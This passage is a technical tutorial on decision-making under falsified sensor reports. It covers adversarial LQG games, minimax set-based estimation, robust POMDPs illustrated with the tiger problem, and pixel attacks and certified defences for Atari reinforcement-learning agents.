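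$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\frac{k^2}{\delta^2},\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=\frac{k\sigma^2r+\delta^2\mu}{k^2\sigma^2+\delta^2}.$$

If the prior mean is 0, the report is 2, and the prior variance, scale and noise variance are all 1, then the new inverse variance is $1+1=2$ and the new variance is 0.5. The new mean is $(2+0)/2=1$, halfway between the prior mean and the report, because the two are equally precise.

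The update rule in the paper also moves the belief on to the next state. The next mean is $\alpha\mu_{\text{new}}+\beta a$, and the next variance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2\sigma^2\delta^2}{k^2\sigma^2+\delta^2}+\omega^2.$$

The fraction is $\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{new}}^2$, so the two rules agree. In the example, the next mean is $-0.5-1.5a$ and the next variance is $0.25\times0.5+1=1.125$.

If the adversary had used a scale of −1, the same report would give a mean of −1 but leave the variance at 0.5, so it would be just as informative, but only to someone who knows the scale's sign.

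The ratio in the information limit is the factor by which the report shrinks the variance for an agent that knows $k$ and $\delta^2$. In the example the factor is 2, which corresponds to half a bit of information. Li and colleagues introduce the limit to keep manipulations small, since large ones would be easy to detect. But it doesn't keep the report close to the truth, because an adversary that turns 100 into −100 without adding noise easily meets it.

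### Fixed and randomised scales

Li and colleagues look for subgame perfect equilibria, in which the players' rules are best replies to each other starting from any step and any belief. The result depends on which scales the adversary may use.

If only one nonzero scale is allowed, there is exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium, that is, one where the adversary does not randomise its choice of $k$ and $\delta^2$. In it, the adversary adds the maximum noise allowed, $\delta^2=k^2\sigma^2/(\lambda-1)$, and the agent updates its mean and acts in proportion to it. The step worked out above is an example of this equilibrium with $\lambda=2$.

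If the adversary can choose between scales, a game of two or more steps has no pure equilibrium. The agent would tune its response to the scale it expects, and that scale would then suit the agent best, so the adversary would switch to another.

When the range includes positive and negative scales, the adversary can randomise the scale so that it averages 0, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose 1 or −1. Li and colleagues let the agent use affine rules, which multiply the report by a number and add a constant. Against this randomised scale, the best multiplier is 0, so the agent acts on the belief it held before the report. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because the receiver treats the message as noise.

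If all the allowed scales have the same sign, the agent still uses the reports, but Li and colleagues can solve only the two-step game. If the scales can range from 1 to 2, the adversary chooses 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. If 0 is one end of the range, no equilibrium exists.

### The value, computed backwards

For the single scale and for the randomised sign, the agent's value with $N$ steps in total has the form

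$$V_t=-P_t\,\mu^2-U_t\,\sigma^2-\omega^2\sum_{j=t+1}^{N}U_j.$$

$P_t$ is the cost per unit of squared mean and $U_t$ the cost per unit of variance. Both are 0 after the last step, and one computes the earlier ones backwards. Writing $P$ and $U$ for the values one step later,

$$\begin{aligned}
P_t&=\theta+\frac{\phi\alpha^2P}{\phi+\beta^2P},\\
U_t&=\theta+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\phi\alpha^2P}{\phi+\beta^2P}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha^2U\quad\text{(single scale)},\\
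U_t&=\theta+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\alpha^2P+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha^2U\quad\text{(randomised sign)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The report resolves a share $(\lambda-1)/\lambda$ of the variance, and the rest carries over to the next step. With a single scale, the agent can correct the resolved part immediately, at a cost of $\phi\alpha^2P/(\phi+\beta^2P)$, about 0.09 in the example. With a random sign, the agent learns how to read the report only after acting, so the deviation persists for another step and the cost is $\alpha^2P$, about 0.52.

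With a single scale and $\lambda=2$, $U$ is 2 at the last step, 2.30 one step earlier and 2.33 the step before that. At earlier steps it settles at 2.34, so the average reward per step in a long game is $-U\omega^2=-2.34$. $U$ settles only if $\lambda>\alpha^2$. Otherwise the agent's uncertainty grows without limit. For example, if the state doubled at every step, each report would have to carry more than one bit for $U$ to settle.

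The table compares the two equilibria with three other cases, calculated for the same system.

| Case, with λ = 2 where there is an attack | Average reward per step |
|---|---:|
| Agent sees the true state | −2.09 |
| Single scale, equilibrium | −2.34 |
| Randomised sign, equilibrium | −2.58 |
| No sensor at all | −2.67 |
| Agent trusts reports, adversary uses a scale of −1 | −14.9 |

An agent that takes the reports at face value would do far better with no sensor, because a reversed report makes it push the state away from 0. If the adversary may use scales below about −1.2, the system becomes unstable and the average reward has no lower limit. The babbling agent does slightly better than one without a sensor only because the adversary reveals the scale afterwards.

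Li and colleagues also test an "alert" agent, which knows about the noise but assumes a fixed scale. It does worse as $\lambda$ rises, even though the adversary then has to be more informative. With less noise, the agent relies more on the reports, but it still gets the sign wrong half the time.

The babbling result needs a correction. Li and colleagues argue that the agent loses nothing by using affine rules, but their proof weights the possible scales by their prior probabilities, which the report can change. Suppose the prior mean is 1 instead of 0, scales 1 and −1 are equally likely, and the other numbers are as before. A report of 2 makes scale 1 more likely, and a report of −2 makes scale −1 more likely. The correct posterior mean is about 1.26 after either report but 0.5 after a report of 0, so an agent that uses the size of the report can beat one that ignores it.

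The guarantee of −2.58 is still valid, because the babbling agent earns at least that much against every allowed adversary. An agent with unrestricted rules might guarantee more, but never more than −2.34, because the adversary can always commit to a single scale.

### Why two numbers are enough

The calculation depends on the belief staying normal and on the agent's actions not affecting how much it will learn. The second condition holds because the formula for the next variance contains neither the report nor the action. In the two-step game, the agent gained by starting with action B because it made an honest report easier to interpret. An LQG controller has no such reason to favor particular actions, so it can estimate the state first and then choose its action as if the estimate were exact. Başar, in *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008), calls such problems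 neutral.

A linear system with Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee that the best rule is linear. Başar's paper discusses a two-step problem, published by Witsenhausen in 1968, in which the controller no longer has its first observation when it chooses its second action. The first action therefore also has to pass information to the second step, and nonlinear rules can do this better than linear ones. With one choice of constants, the best linear rule has a loss of 0.90, and a simple nonlinear rule has a loss of 0.52. Oddly, the problem is easier when two opponents each control one step. This zero-sum version has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use linear rules.

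The belief would also stop being normal if the adversary kept its scales secret. After one toss between two scales, it would be a mixture of two normal curves, and after ten tosses it could be a mixture of 1,024. More generally, *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the best estimate is intractable for arbitrary noise distributions. It also proves that an adversary who may choose any noise distribution close enough to a Gaussian one does best with Gaussian noise of larger variance, so linear control remains optimal. However, the paper's adversary must keep the different sources of noise uncorrelated, so it cannot reverse the sign of the state, because the resulting error of $-2s$ would be correlated with the state.

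In the spacecraft game, neither player sees everything, so each must form beliefs about the other's beliefs, which isn't necessary in a one-sided game. Guan and colleagues compute the players' best replies in turn, and each round adds a layer of beliefs to the filter. In their experiments, the value of the game stops changing after a few rounds, so the higher layers add little.

Without a usable formula, one can train a filter. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) did this for a pole balanced on a cart. They trained one neural network to correct the sensor readings while another learned to falsify them. Redundant sensors help here. The controller receives both the sine and the cosine of the pole's angle, and their squares must add to 1, so changing only the sine makes the readings visibly inconsistent.

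### Tracking the set of possible states

Minimax control handles false measurements by bounding each error instead of giving it a probability. This approach goes back to Witsenhausen's *Minimax controls for uncertain systems* (1966). In place of a belief, the controller keeps the set of states consistent with every observation so far. Witsenhausen's *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* (1968) shows how to update this set.

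On the system above, suppose the controller knows that the state is between −2 and 2 and that the report is off by at most 1. A report of 2 means that the state is between 1 and 3. Only states in both intervals remain possible:

$$[-2,2]\cap[1,3]=[1,2].$$

If the noise $z$ is also at most 1 in size, the next state lies in

$$-0.5\,[1,2]-1.5a+[-1,1]=[-2,\,0.5]-1.5a.$$

An action of −0.5 centres this interval on 0, so the next state lies between −1.25 and 1.25. This action also minimises the worst-case value of the cost $2s_{t+1}^2+a^2$. A Gaussian controller with the earlier belief, mean 1 and variance 0.5, would minimise the average of the same cost with an action of only −0.27.

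The set can also show that an assumption is false. A report of 4 would put the state between 3 and 5, which doesn't overlap with the earlier set $[-2,2]$, so either the sensor error exceeded its bound or the earlier set was wrong. The Gaussian controller would simply move its mean to 2. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) develops this check into a method for finding falsified sensors. The method calculates the possible states from the sensors known to be secure, and designs control inputs that make the other sensors' false readings incompatible with those states.

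Bertsekas and Rhodes used such sets for control in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (1971). Their controller must keep the state inside a given region at every step, and they treat nature as an active adversary. They found exactly when this is possible with perfect measurements, but only sufficient conditions when the measurements are corrupted, so their test can fail even when a safe controller exists.

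In a companion paper on estimation, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) found a close link to the Gaussian formulas. If a single budget limits the weighted sum of all squared errors over the run, the set of possible states is an ellipsoid whose centre follows the same equations as the Gaussian mean. For the earlier example, let the square of the starting state and the square of the report error add up to at most 4. After a report of 2,

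$$s^2+(2-s)^2\le4,\quad\text{so}\quad 0\le s\le2.$$

The centre is 1, the same as the Gaussian mean. In practice, each error more often has its own limit at every step. The exact set is then usually not an ellipsoid, so it is enclosed in one. This is safe, but the ellipsoid includes states that the measurements have ruled out.

In one dimension, an interval is enough. In higher dimensions, it is harder to find a shape that stays manageable when the controller adds noise and intersects sets. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) describes the options. General polytopes can represent the sets exactly for linear systems, but the computation needed to add two of them can grow exponentially with the dimension. Zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about a centre, take little computation to add, but the intersection of two zonotopes may not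 be a zonotope. Constrained zonotopes handle both operations, but their description keeps growing until the program simplifies it.

### What each controller assumes

If the report is off by at most 1, it lies in the set $B(s)=[s-1,s+1]$, which corresponds to a perturbation budget of 1. The set update therefore holds for every adversary within that budget, including one that sees the state and remembers the whole history. The update doesn't use the adversary's rule $\nu$, so it avoids the circular reasoning that made beliefs hard to determine in the two-step game. The Gaussian update, by contrast, requires the scale and the noise variance, which the agent in the LQG game knows only because the adversary reveals them.

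However, the set contains no information about which states are likely. The worst-case controller is designed for the ends of the interval even if they almost never occur, and a single error beyond the bound can permanently remove the true state from the set. The Gaussian controller allows for errors of any size, as long as large ones are rare enough to fit the normal curve.

LQG control always separates estimation from control, so the controller can choose its action from the estimate alone. Bertsekas and Rhodes showed in 1973 that a minimax controller splits into an estimator and an actuator only under certain conditions, and that the split simplifies the computation only for a limited class of problems.

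Both controllers respond similarly when the sign may be reversed. If the scale may be 1 or −1, a report of 2 means that the state is in either $[-2,-1]$ or $[1,2]$. Without any action, the next state lies between −2 and 2, and a push in either direction increases its largest possible distance from 0. The worst-case controller therefore does nothing, like the babbling agent with a prior mean of 0. The report still shows that the state is at least 1 away from 0, and a second sensor that gave only the sign would show which side of 0 the state is on.

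## The tiger problem with an uncertain sensor: sets of beliefs

An agent that knows a sensor's error rates only roughly can't calculate a single belief, but it can keep a set of beliefs, one for each error rate it considers possible.

The usual test case is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues described in 1998. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the version here, the agent knows only that this accuracy lies between 0.75 and 0.9. The game ends when the agent opens a door, and rewards are not discounted.

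### Updating every candidate

The two sides start out equally likely, so the odds of left to right are 1. If the accuracy is $\theta$, a sound from the left multiplies the odds by $\theta/(1-\theta)$, which is 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. A sound from the right divides them by the same factor. Updating each candidate accuracy separately gives these beliefs that the tiger is on the left:

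| Sounds heard | Accuracy fixed once | Accuracy re-chosen at each step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left | 0.75 to 0.9 | 0.75 to 0.9 |
| Left, left | 0.9 to 0.988 | 0.9 to 0.988 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Five of each | 0.5 | 0.004 to 0.996 |

If the sensor's accuracy is fixed, one sound from each side leaves the odds unchanged. If the accuracy can change between sounds, the first sound may multiply the odds by 3 and the second divide them by 9, or the first may multiply them by 9 and the second divide them by 3. Even odds can therefore end up anywhere from 1/3 to 3. After five sounds from each side, the range is 1/243 to 243, so the agent knows almost nothing about where the tiger is.

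A microphone that never changes but may work better on one side than the other is an intermediate case. After one sound from each side, the belief lies between 0.32 and 0.68.

### Robust POMDPs

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, introduced the general model. As in a robust MDP, the probabilities may be anything in an uncertainty set, but now the agent doesn't see the state. Let $p(s',o|s,a)$ be the probability of moving to state $s'$ and observing $o$. The worst-case value of a belief satisfies

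$$V(b)=\max_a\min_p\sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}p(s',o|s,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief under the same $p$. Osogami proved that $V$ is convex whenever the uncertainty set is, so the alpha-vectors used for Freeway work here too.

In this model, nature may choose different probabilities for each state. The state-adversarial MDP is therefore a special case, in which the transitions are known and nature may put any probabilities on the reports in $B(s)$. Nature has much less power in the tiger problem, where the sensor is right at least 75% of the time and wrong at least 10% of the time, so nature controls only the remaining 15% of the reports. An adversary who picked every report could make listening useless, and the agent could then do no better than open a random door at once, for an average reward of −45.

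With the limited adversary, the agent can still come out ahead. Suppose it listens until one side leads by a certain number of sounds and then opens the other door. Its average return is:

| Lead required | Accuracy 0.75 | Accuracy 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | −4.20 | 6.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 6.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 4.98 |

A lead of 4 is the best rule for an accuracy of 0.75, and it guarantees 0.85 over the whole range. The guarantee holds even if nature knows where the tiger is and chooses a new accuracy before every sound, because each correct sound improves the agent's prospects, so nature gains nothing by making one more likely. The minimax value is therefore 0.85 under both assumptions, even though they lead to very different sets of beliefs.

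Securing the guarantee lowers the return by 1.24 if the sensor turns out to be good. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out a more general problem with worst-case returns, which is that if all models are allowed, the worst one can give no reward whatever the agent does. The paper focuses instead on regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true model. Of the three rules, a lead of 3 has the smallest maximum regret, about 0.35.

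To act on a robust policy, Osogami's agent keeps a single belief and updates it with the worst-case probabilities. In the tiger problem, it treats the sensor as 75% accurate. But nature doesn't have to use those probabilities, and in the two-step game an agent can lose its guarantee by choosing arbitrarily among the actions that look best for an equilibrium belief. Osogami tested the method on Heaven and Hell, a maze in which the agent can detour to a sign that shows which of two exits is good. The sign is wrong with a nominal probability of 0.1, but this may be off by a constant factor. The solver found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

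### When nature chooses

The tiger problem has the same value whether the accuracy is fixed or re-chosen at each step, but this isn't true in general. Bovy and colleagues construct a small robust POMDP with a value of $66\tfrac23$ if nature chooses once and $65\tfrac12$ if it may choose again at each step. Letting nature choose again can never help the agent, since nature can repeat its first choice.

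In a robust MDP where nature chooses separately for each state and action, the agent needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Under partial observation, the agent's action depends on its earlier observations. If nature can change its choice, it uses those observations too, which lowers the agent's return in the example.

Bovy and colleagues describe one intermediate case, in which a city tries out different positions for monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one. A delivery drone's chance of being caught can change during the trial and is fixed afterwards.

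Their example about the order of moves shows a larger difference. One probability between 0.1 and 0.9 affects the outcomes of two actions. If nature sees the agent's action first, it picks 0.1 against one action and 0.9 against the other, and the value is 30. If nature chooses first, its best choice is 0.5 and the value is 150. The order makes no difference in the tiger problem, because the sensor's accuracy matters only when the agent listens.

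Many papers leave these assumptions implicit. Bovy and colleagues classify Osogami's method and three later ones as assuming that the agent moves first and nature can re-choose the model. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2021) assumes that nature moves first and chooses once. One of the other papers defines its problem with a fixed model but solves it as if nature could re-choose, so its guarantee is valid but may be too low.

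With a finite number of steps, Bovy and colleagues prove that max-min equals min-max for every version. They leave the endless discounted case open.

### A good plan can look bad after a report

Suppose the tiger is on the left with probability 0.8. The agent hears one sound, must then name the tiger's side, and loses 1 if it is wrong.

The best worst-case plan chosen before listening is to say "left" whatever the sound. At an accuracy of 0.75, a sound from the right lowers the belief in left only to 0.57, so "left" is still the better answer. This plan is wrong 20% of the time at any accuracy, and no other plan can guarantee a lower error rate.

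Now the agent hears a sound from the right. Across the possible accuracies, its belief in left ranges from 0.31 to 0.57. Saying "left" could therefore be wrong with probability up to 0.69 and saying "right" with probability up to 0.57, while a coin toss is wrong with probability 0.5. An agent that recomputes the worst case here will toss a coin, although it planned to say "left" and could have foreseen this situation. If it always does this, its overall error rate can reach 22.5%.

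The conflict arises because the accuracy that is worst for the whole plan differs from the accuracy that is worst after this particular report. An accuracy of 0.9 makes "left" a bad answer after a sound from the right. But it also makes such sounds rarer, and it makes "left" wrong less than 3% of the time after a sound from the left. Once the agent has heard a sound from the right, it counts the harm from high accuracy but not the benefit.

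*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains such conflicts by distinguishing two games against a bookie. In the first, the bookie picks the probabilities before the report, and the agent should keep to its original plan. In the second, the bookie picks them after seeing the report, and the agent should update and then guard against the worst case. Nature sets the sensor's accuracy before the agent hears the sound, even if it chooses again at every step, so the first game applies and the tiger agent should say "left".

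They also prove that the conflict disappears if the set of models is rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of an allowed distribution of reports with an allowed updated belief for each report. The tiger problem's set isn't rectangular, because an accuracy of 0.9 after one sound can't be combined with 0.75 after the other. Adding the missing combinations would make the coin toss optimal both before and after the report, but would raise the guaranteed error rate from 20% to 22.5%.

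The same conflict occurs when an adversary picks the reports. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and the contestant has chosen door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, must open another door without the car, so he has a choice only when the car is behind door 1. The best worst-case plan is to switch, which loses a third of the time. Grünwald and Halpern add a small cost $\epsilon$ for switching. Always switching is still the best plan, but a contestant who updates on the host's report and then guards against the worst case switches with probability $1/(2+\epsilon)$, slightly less than half, and one who ignores the report stays with door 1.

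### When to ignore a report

An earlier paper, *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014), describes a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is and then learns the patient's address, but has no idea how addresses relate to the diseases. If the doctor updates on the address under every possible relationship, the probability of tuberculosis could be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the address. Statisticians call this widening dilation. A doctor who ignores the address is wrong with probability $\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of tuberculosis before learning the address, while one who updates and then guards against the worst case tosses a coin and is wrong half the time.

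Their later paper shows more generally that some optimal plan ignores the report if, for every allowed prior over the states, the set includes a model with that prior in which the report is independent of the state. Using the report cannot help under the independent model, and a plan that ignores the report does equally well under all models with the same prior.

This explains why the agent could ignore the reports without lowering its guarantee in the three-state problem, and also in the two-step game when the adversary has memory.

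The tiger's sensor doesn't meet the condition, because its accuracy is always above 0.5. If both sides are equally likely, following the sound is wrong at most a quarter of the time, while ignoring it is wrong half the time. But the agent that always says "left" shows that the condition isn't necessary.

### A finite list of models

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies problems where nature picks one model from a finite list at the start and the agent needs a single policy for all of them. The models might come from several experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird.

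They make the choice of model part of the hidden state. If the sensor's accuracy is either 0.75 or 0.9, the tiger problem has four states, one for each combination of the tiger's side and the accuracy. The agent knows neither at the start, and nature chooses the initial belief instead of the model. They call this an adversarial-belief POMDP and prove that it is a special case of a one-sided game.

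Because the adversary chooses only the initial belief, an ordinary POMDP solver can compute the alpha-vectors. A linear program then finds the initial belief with the lowest value, and its dual gives the agent a probability distribution over plans. The AB-HSVI algorithm alternates between searching from the current worst belief and recomputing that belief.

The tests had a time limit of one hour. In RockSample, a rover has to find out which rocks are worth sampling. On a 3-by-3 grid with one good rock, finding a robust policy took 2.11 times as long as solving all the models separately when there were two models, 17.68 times with three, and 65.09 times with four.

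The solver finished on five of the seven sizes of the bird problem when the models differed only in their observations, two when they differed in their transitions, and one when they differed in both. This suggests that uncertainty about sensors is easier to handle. But the instances were randomly generated in a search for hard ones, so the counts may not carry over to real problems.

This adversary can do as much harm as one who picks every report, even though it chooses only once and can't react to anything. On the ring road, the adversary chose between two observation models with a single coin toss, and no other adversary could have made the shuttle do worse.

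### How much error a finished policy can tolerate

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start from a finished policy and a minimum acceptable return, and ask how far the observation probabilities can move from their assumed values before the return falls below that minimum. One of their examples is a lunar rover whose sensors may degrade during its mission.

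A larger allowed deviation can only lower the worst-case return, so bisection can find the largest deviation at which a policy still earns a required return. For example, the tiger policy that requires a lead of 2 is designed for an accuracy of 0.9, and the requirement here is that it at least break even. It earns 6.22 at 0.9 and −4.20 at 0.75. Halfway between, at 0.825, it earns 2.45, so the break-even accuracy is lower than 0.825. At 0.7875 it earns −0.47, so the break-even accuracy is higher than 0.7875. Further steps narrow it to 0.793, so the policy tolerates a drop of about 0.107. The policy that requires a lead of 4 tolerates a drop of about 0.164.

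Kraske and colleagues consider both fixed deviations and ones that depend on the history. The history-dependent adversary is stronger, but its worst case is easier to compute, since their algorithm takes polynomial time for it and up to exponential time for fixed deviations. If the policy has finite memory, the stronger adversary only needs to track the contents of that memory, which for the first tiger policy is the current lead. It can then choose a deviation separately for each combination of state and memory content, whereas a fixed deviation has to apply to all of them. The implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states.

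Both adversaries know the policy, and their deviations can depend on the state, but they can only change how often each report occurs. If the allowed deviation covered all probabilities, the history-dependent adversary could pick every report.

### Robust POMDPs as games

Latha, Reji and colleagues proved in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (August 2026) that robust POMDPs and partially observable games can be translated into each other in polynomial time. Their results concern logical goals, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. In their model, nature sees the agent's action and chooses the probabilities again at each step, separately for each state and action.

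A robust POMDP can be turned into a game by giving nature a move for each corner of the uncertainty set. For the tiger's sensor, the corners are accuracies of 0.75 and 0.9, and nature can produce any accuracy in between by choosing randomly between them. In the one-sided version, nature sees the state, so it can be as strong as an adversary who picks every report, depending on the uncertainty set.

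The translation lets known results about games be applied to robust POMDPs. If the tiger agent's goal is to open the safe door, then with a required lead of $k$ it succeeds with probability at least $3^k/(3^k+1)$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows but never reaches it. For one-sided robust POMDPs in general, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy reaches a target with probability exactly 1. No algorithm can decide in every case whether policies can bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, or whether the best achievable probability is at least some given number. HSVI still converges because it approximates discounted returns and can therefore neglect what happens far in the future.

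## Pong with altered pixels: robust training and certificates

Neural networks can fail even when the altered pixels hide no information about the game, a weakness that the exact Freeway calculation left out. In Pong, two players return a ball with their paddles until one has 21 points, so the score difference runs from −21 to 21. A well-trained network wins by 21 to 0, but pixel changes too small to see can make it move the paddle the wrong way.

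Huang and colleagues showed this in 2017 on Pong and three other Atari games, with agents from three training algorithms. They used the fast gradient sign method, which came from research on image classifiers. The attacker first computes a gradient, which tells it for each pixel whether brightening or darkening would weaken the network's preference for its chosen action. It then moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

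$$\hat x=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $J$ grows as the network becomes less inclined to take the action it chose for the original image.

Tiny changes to each pixel are enough because their effects add up. The network's input was the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If the output were a weighted sum of these numbers with weights $w_i$, the attack would change it by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, since it shifts every pixel so that the effects all have the same sign. With $\epsilon=1/255$ and weights of equal size, this has the same effect as switching about 111 pixels between black and white, each in the most harmful direction. Many networks are close to linear over short distances, even though they are not linear overall.

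In many cases, $\epsilon=0.001$ cut the score by half or more. A standard image has 256 brightness levels, and 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between two of them. Rounding to the nearest level would restore the original image, so this attack works only if the attacker can alter the image after rounding. Later experiments mostly use a budget of $1/255$, which is one full level and so survives rounding.

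Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In one Pong example, the best such attack draws a false ball below the real one. This is a false report about the game itself, like the shifted GPS position, and it is impossible when each pixel can change by only one level. Perturbations computed on another agent trained for the same game also lowered scores, though by less, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's network.

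### Training the network to keep its action

One defence is to attack the agent during training so that it learns to withstand attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2020 by attacking half of the training frames. They compared it with their own method, SA-DQN, which adds a penalty (a regulariser) for actions that change under attack. They trained one version of SA-DQN by searching for harmful perturbations and another by computing bounds on the network's output. The table shows average scores over 50 episodes, with and without a ten-step gradient attack at $1/255$.

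| Training | Pong | Pong, attacked | Freeway | Freeway, attacked | BankHeist | BankHeist, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 1,308 | 56 |
| DQN on attacked frames | 10.1 | −21.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 1,126 | 9 |
| SA-DQN, search | 21.0 | 21.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 1,245 | 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Training on attacked frames made the agents worse at the ordinary game and did not help them under attack. An agent's mistakes affect which situations it learns from next, whereas an image classifier sees the same training pictures however badly it performs. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of training was often unstable. Behzadan and Munir had tried it on Atari games in 2017 and raised the attacked Pong score from −21 to −5. That is still a clear loss, but the improvement shows that the outcome depends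 on the details of the training.

Both versions of SA-DQN keep the full score in Pong. In Freeway, the version trained with bounds scores four points lower than the standard agent when there is no attack, and its score does not drop further under attack. The other version plays almost as well as the standard agent, but only when it is not attacked. Making the attack five times longer did not lower the scores of the agents trained with bounds.

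### The bound behind the regulariser

The penalty comes from a theorem about how much an attack can cost (Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper). Let $D$ be the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that any allowed report can cause:

$$D=\max_s\max_{r\in B(s)}\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|r)\big|.$$

The sum with its factor of one half is the total variation distance. If an agent moves up with probability 0.9 on the true frame and 0.7 on the false one, and moves down otherwise, the distance is 0.2. For a memoryless policy $\pi$ and its worst adversary $\nu^*$, the theorem says

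$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\big]\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward.

The proof compares $\pi$ with the policy that results from the attack, $\pi'(a|s)=\pi(a|\nu^*(s))$. In every state, their action probabilities differ by at most $D$. A different action can change the immediate reward, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets. It can also lead to states the agent would not otherwise have visited, which accounts for the other term. Zhang and colleagues take the bound on this second effect from earlier work by Achiam and colleagues on limiting how much a policy changes during training.

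With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is $2\times(1+0.99/0.0001)=19{,}802$. The return always lies between 0 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 100, and the theorem's bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.005. A DQN agent chooses its action deterministically, so $D$ is either 0 or 1. If one allowed report in one state changes the action, $D$ is 1 and the bound is an uninformative 19,802.

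Zhang and colleagues don't give a tighter bound, but a short argument yields one. Imagine the attacked and unattacked agents playing side by side with the same luck. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most $D$, and until that happens they collect the same rewards. If they first differ at step $t$, the attack can cost at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Averaging over $t$ gives

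$$\text{loss}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{D}{1-\gamma+\gamma D}.$$

This bound never exceeds 100. It is 9.1 for $D=0.001$ and 50.3 for $D=0.01$, while the theorem gives 19.8 and 198. It can't be improved without knowing more about the game, because the loss is exactly this large when the first wrong action ends all reward and the attack raises the probability of a wrong action from 0 to $D$. Wrong actions do far less harm in Pong, where they lose no reward while the ball is at the other end.

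So the theorem justifies training the agent to reduce $D$, but we can't use it to predict how robust the agent will be. If no allowed report changes the action probabilities, then $D=0$ and an attack doesn't lower the agent's reward, as with the coin toss in the three-state problem. But an agent that never moves its paddle also has $D=0$, so the penalty has to be balanced against the ordinary goal of playing well. Training also replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over sampled ones, so the agent may still be vulnerable in states it rarely saw.

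For Q-learning, Zhang and colleagues use a hinge penalty. Let $a^*(s)$ be the action with the highest value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ on the true frame, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The penalty is

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{r\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*(s)}\big[Q_\theta(r,a)-Q_\theta(r,a^*(s))\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

The bracket measures how far another action's value can exceed that of the original choice on the worst allowed report. If another action can lead by 0.3, the term for that frame is 0.3, and training reduces it. Once the original action leads by at least $c$ on every allowed report, the term stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training on that frame. This makes sense only if the same action is right for nearby frames, which is also the assumption behind the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP. Zhang and colleagues use related penalties for simulated robots, whose actions are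 continuous.

### Proving that an action cannot change

Computing the penalty requires the worst report in $B(s)$, which is hard to find exactly, and a gradient search may miss it. The alternative is to compute a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can output for the allowed reports. The range may be wider than necessary, but if the chosen action scores highest throughout it, this gives a proof, called an action certificate, that no attack within the budget can change the action.

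For example, suppose a network has two input pixels, $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0.2$, and one hidden unit, $h=\max(0,\,2x_1-3x_2)$. The value of "up" minus the value of "down" is $1-h$, which is 0.6 on the true frame. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Then $2x_1-3x_2$ lies between $0.8-0.9=-0.1$ and $1.2-0.3=0.9$, so $h$ lies between 0 and 0.9. "Up" leads by at least 0.1, so the action is certified. With a budget of 0.15, $h$ can reach 1.15, and the certificate fails.

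A large network needs the same calculation layer by layer, and the computed ranges become wider than the true ones. For example, subtracting a pixel from itself gives 0, but a program that tracks only the pixel's range will compute a range of possible differences. SA-DQN limits this error with convex relaxation, which encloses each kink in the network between straight lines. Training with these bounds also favours networks for which the bounds are tight.

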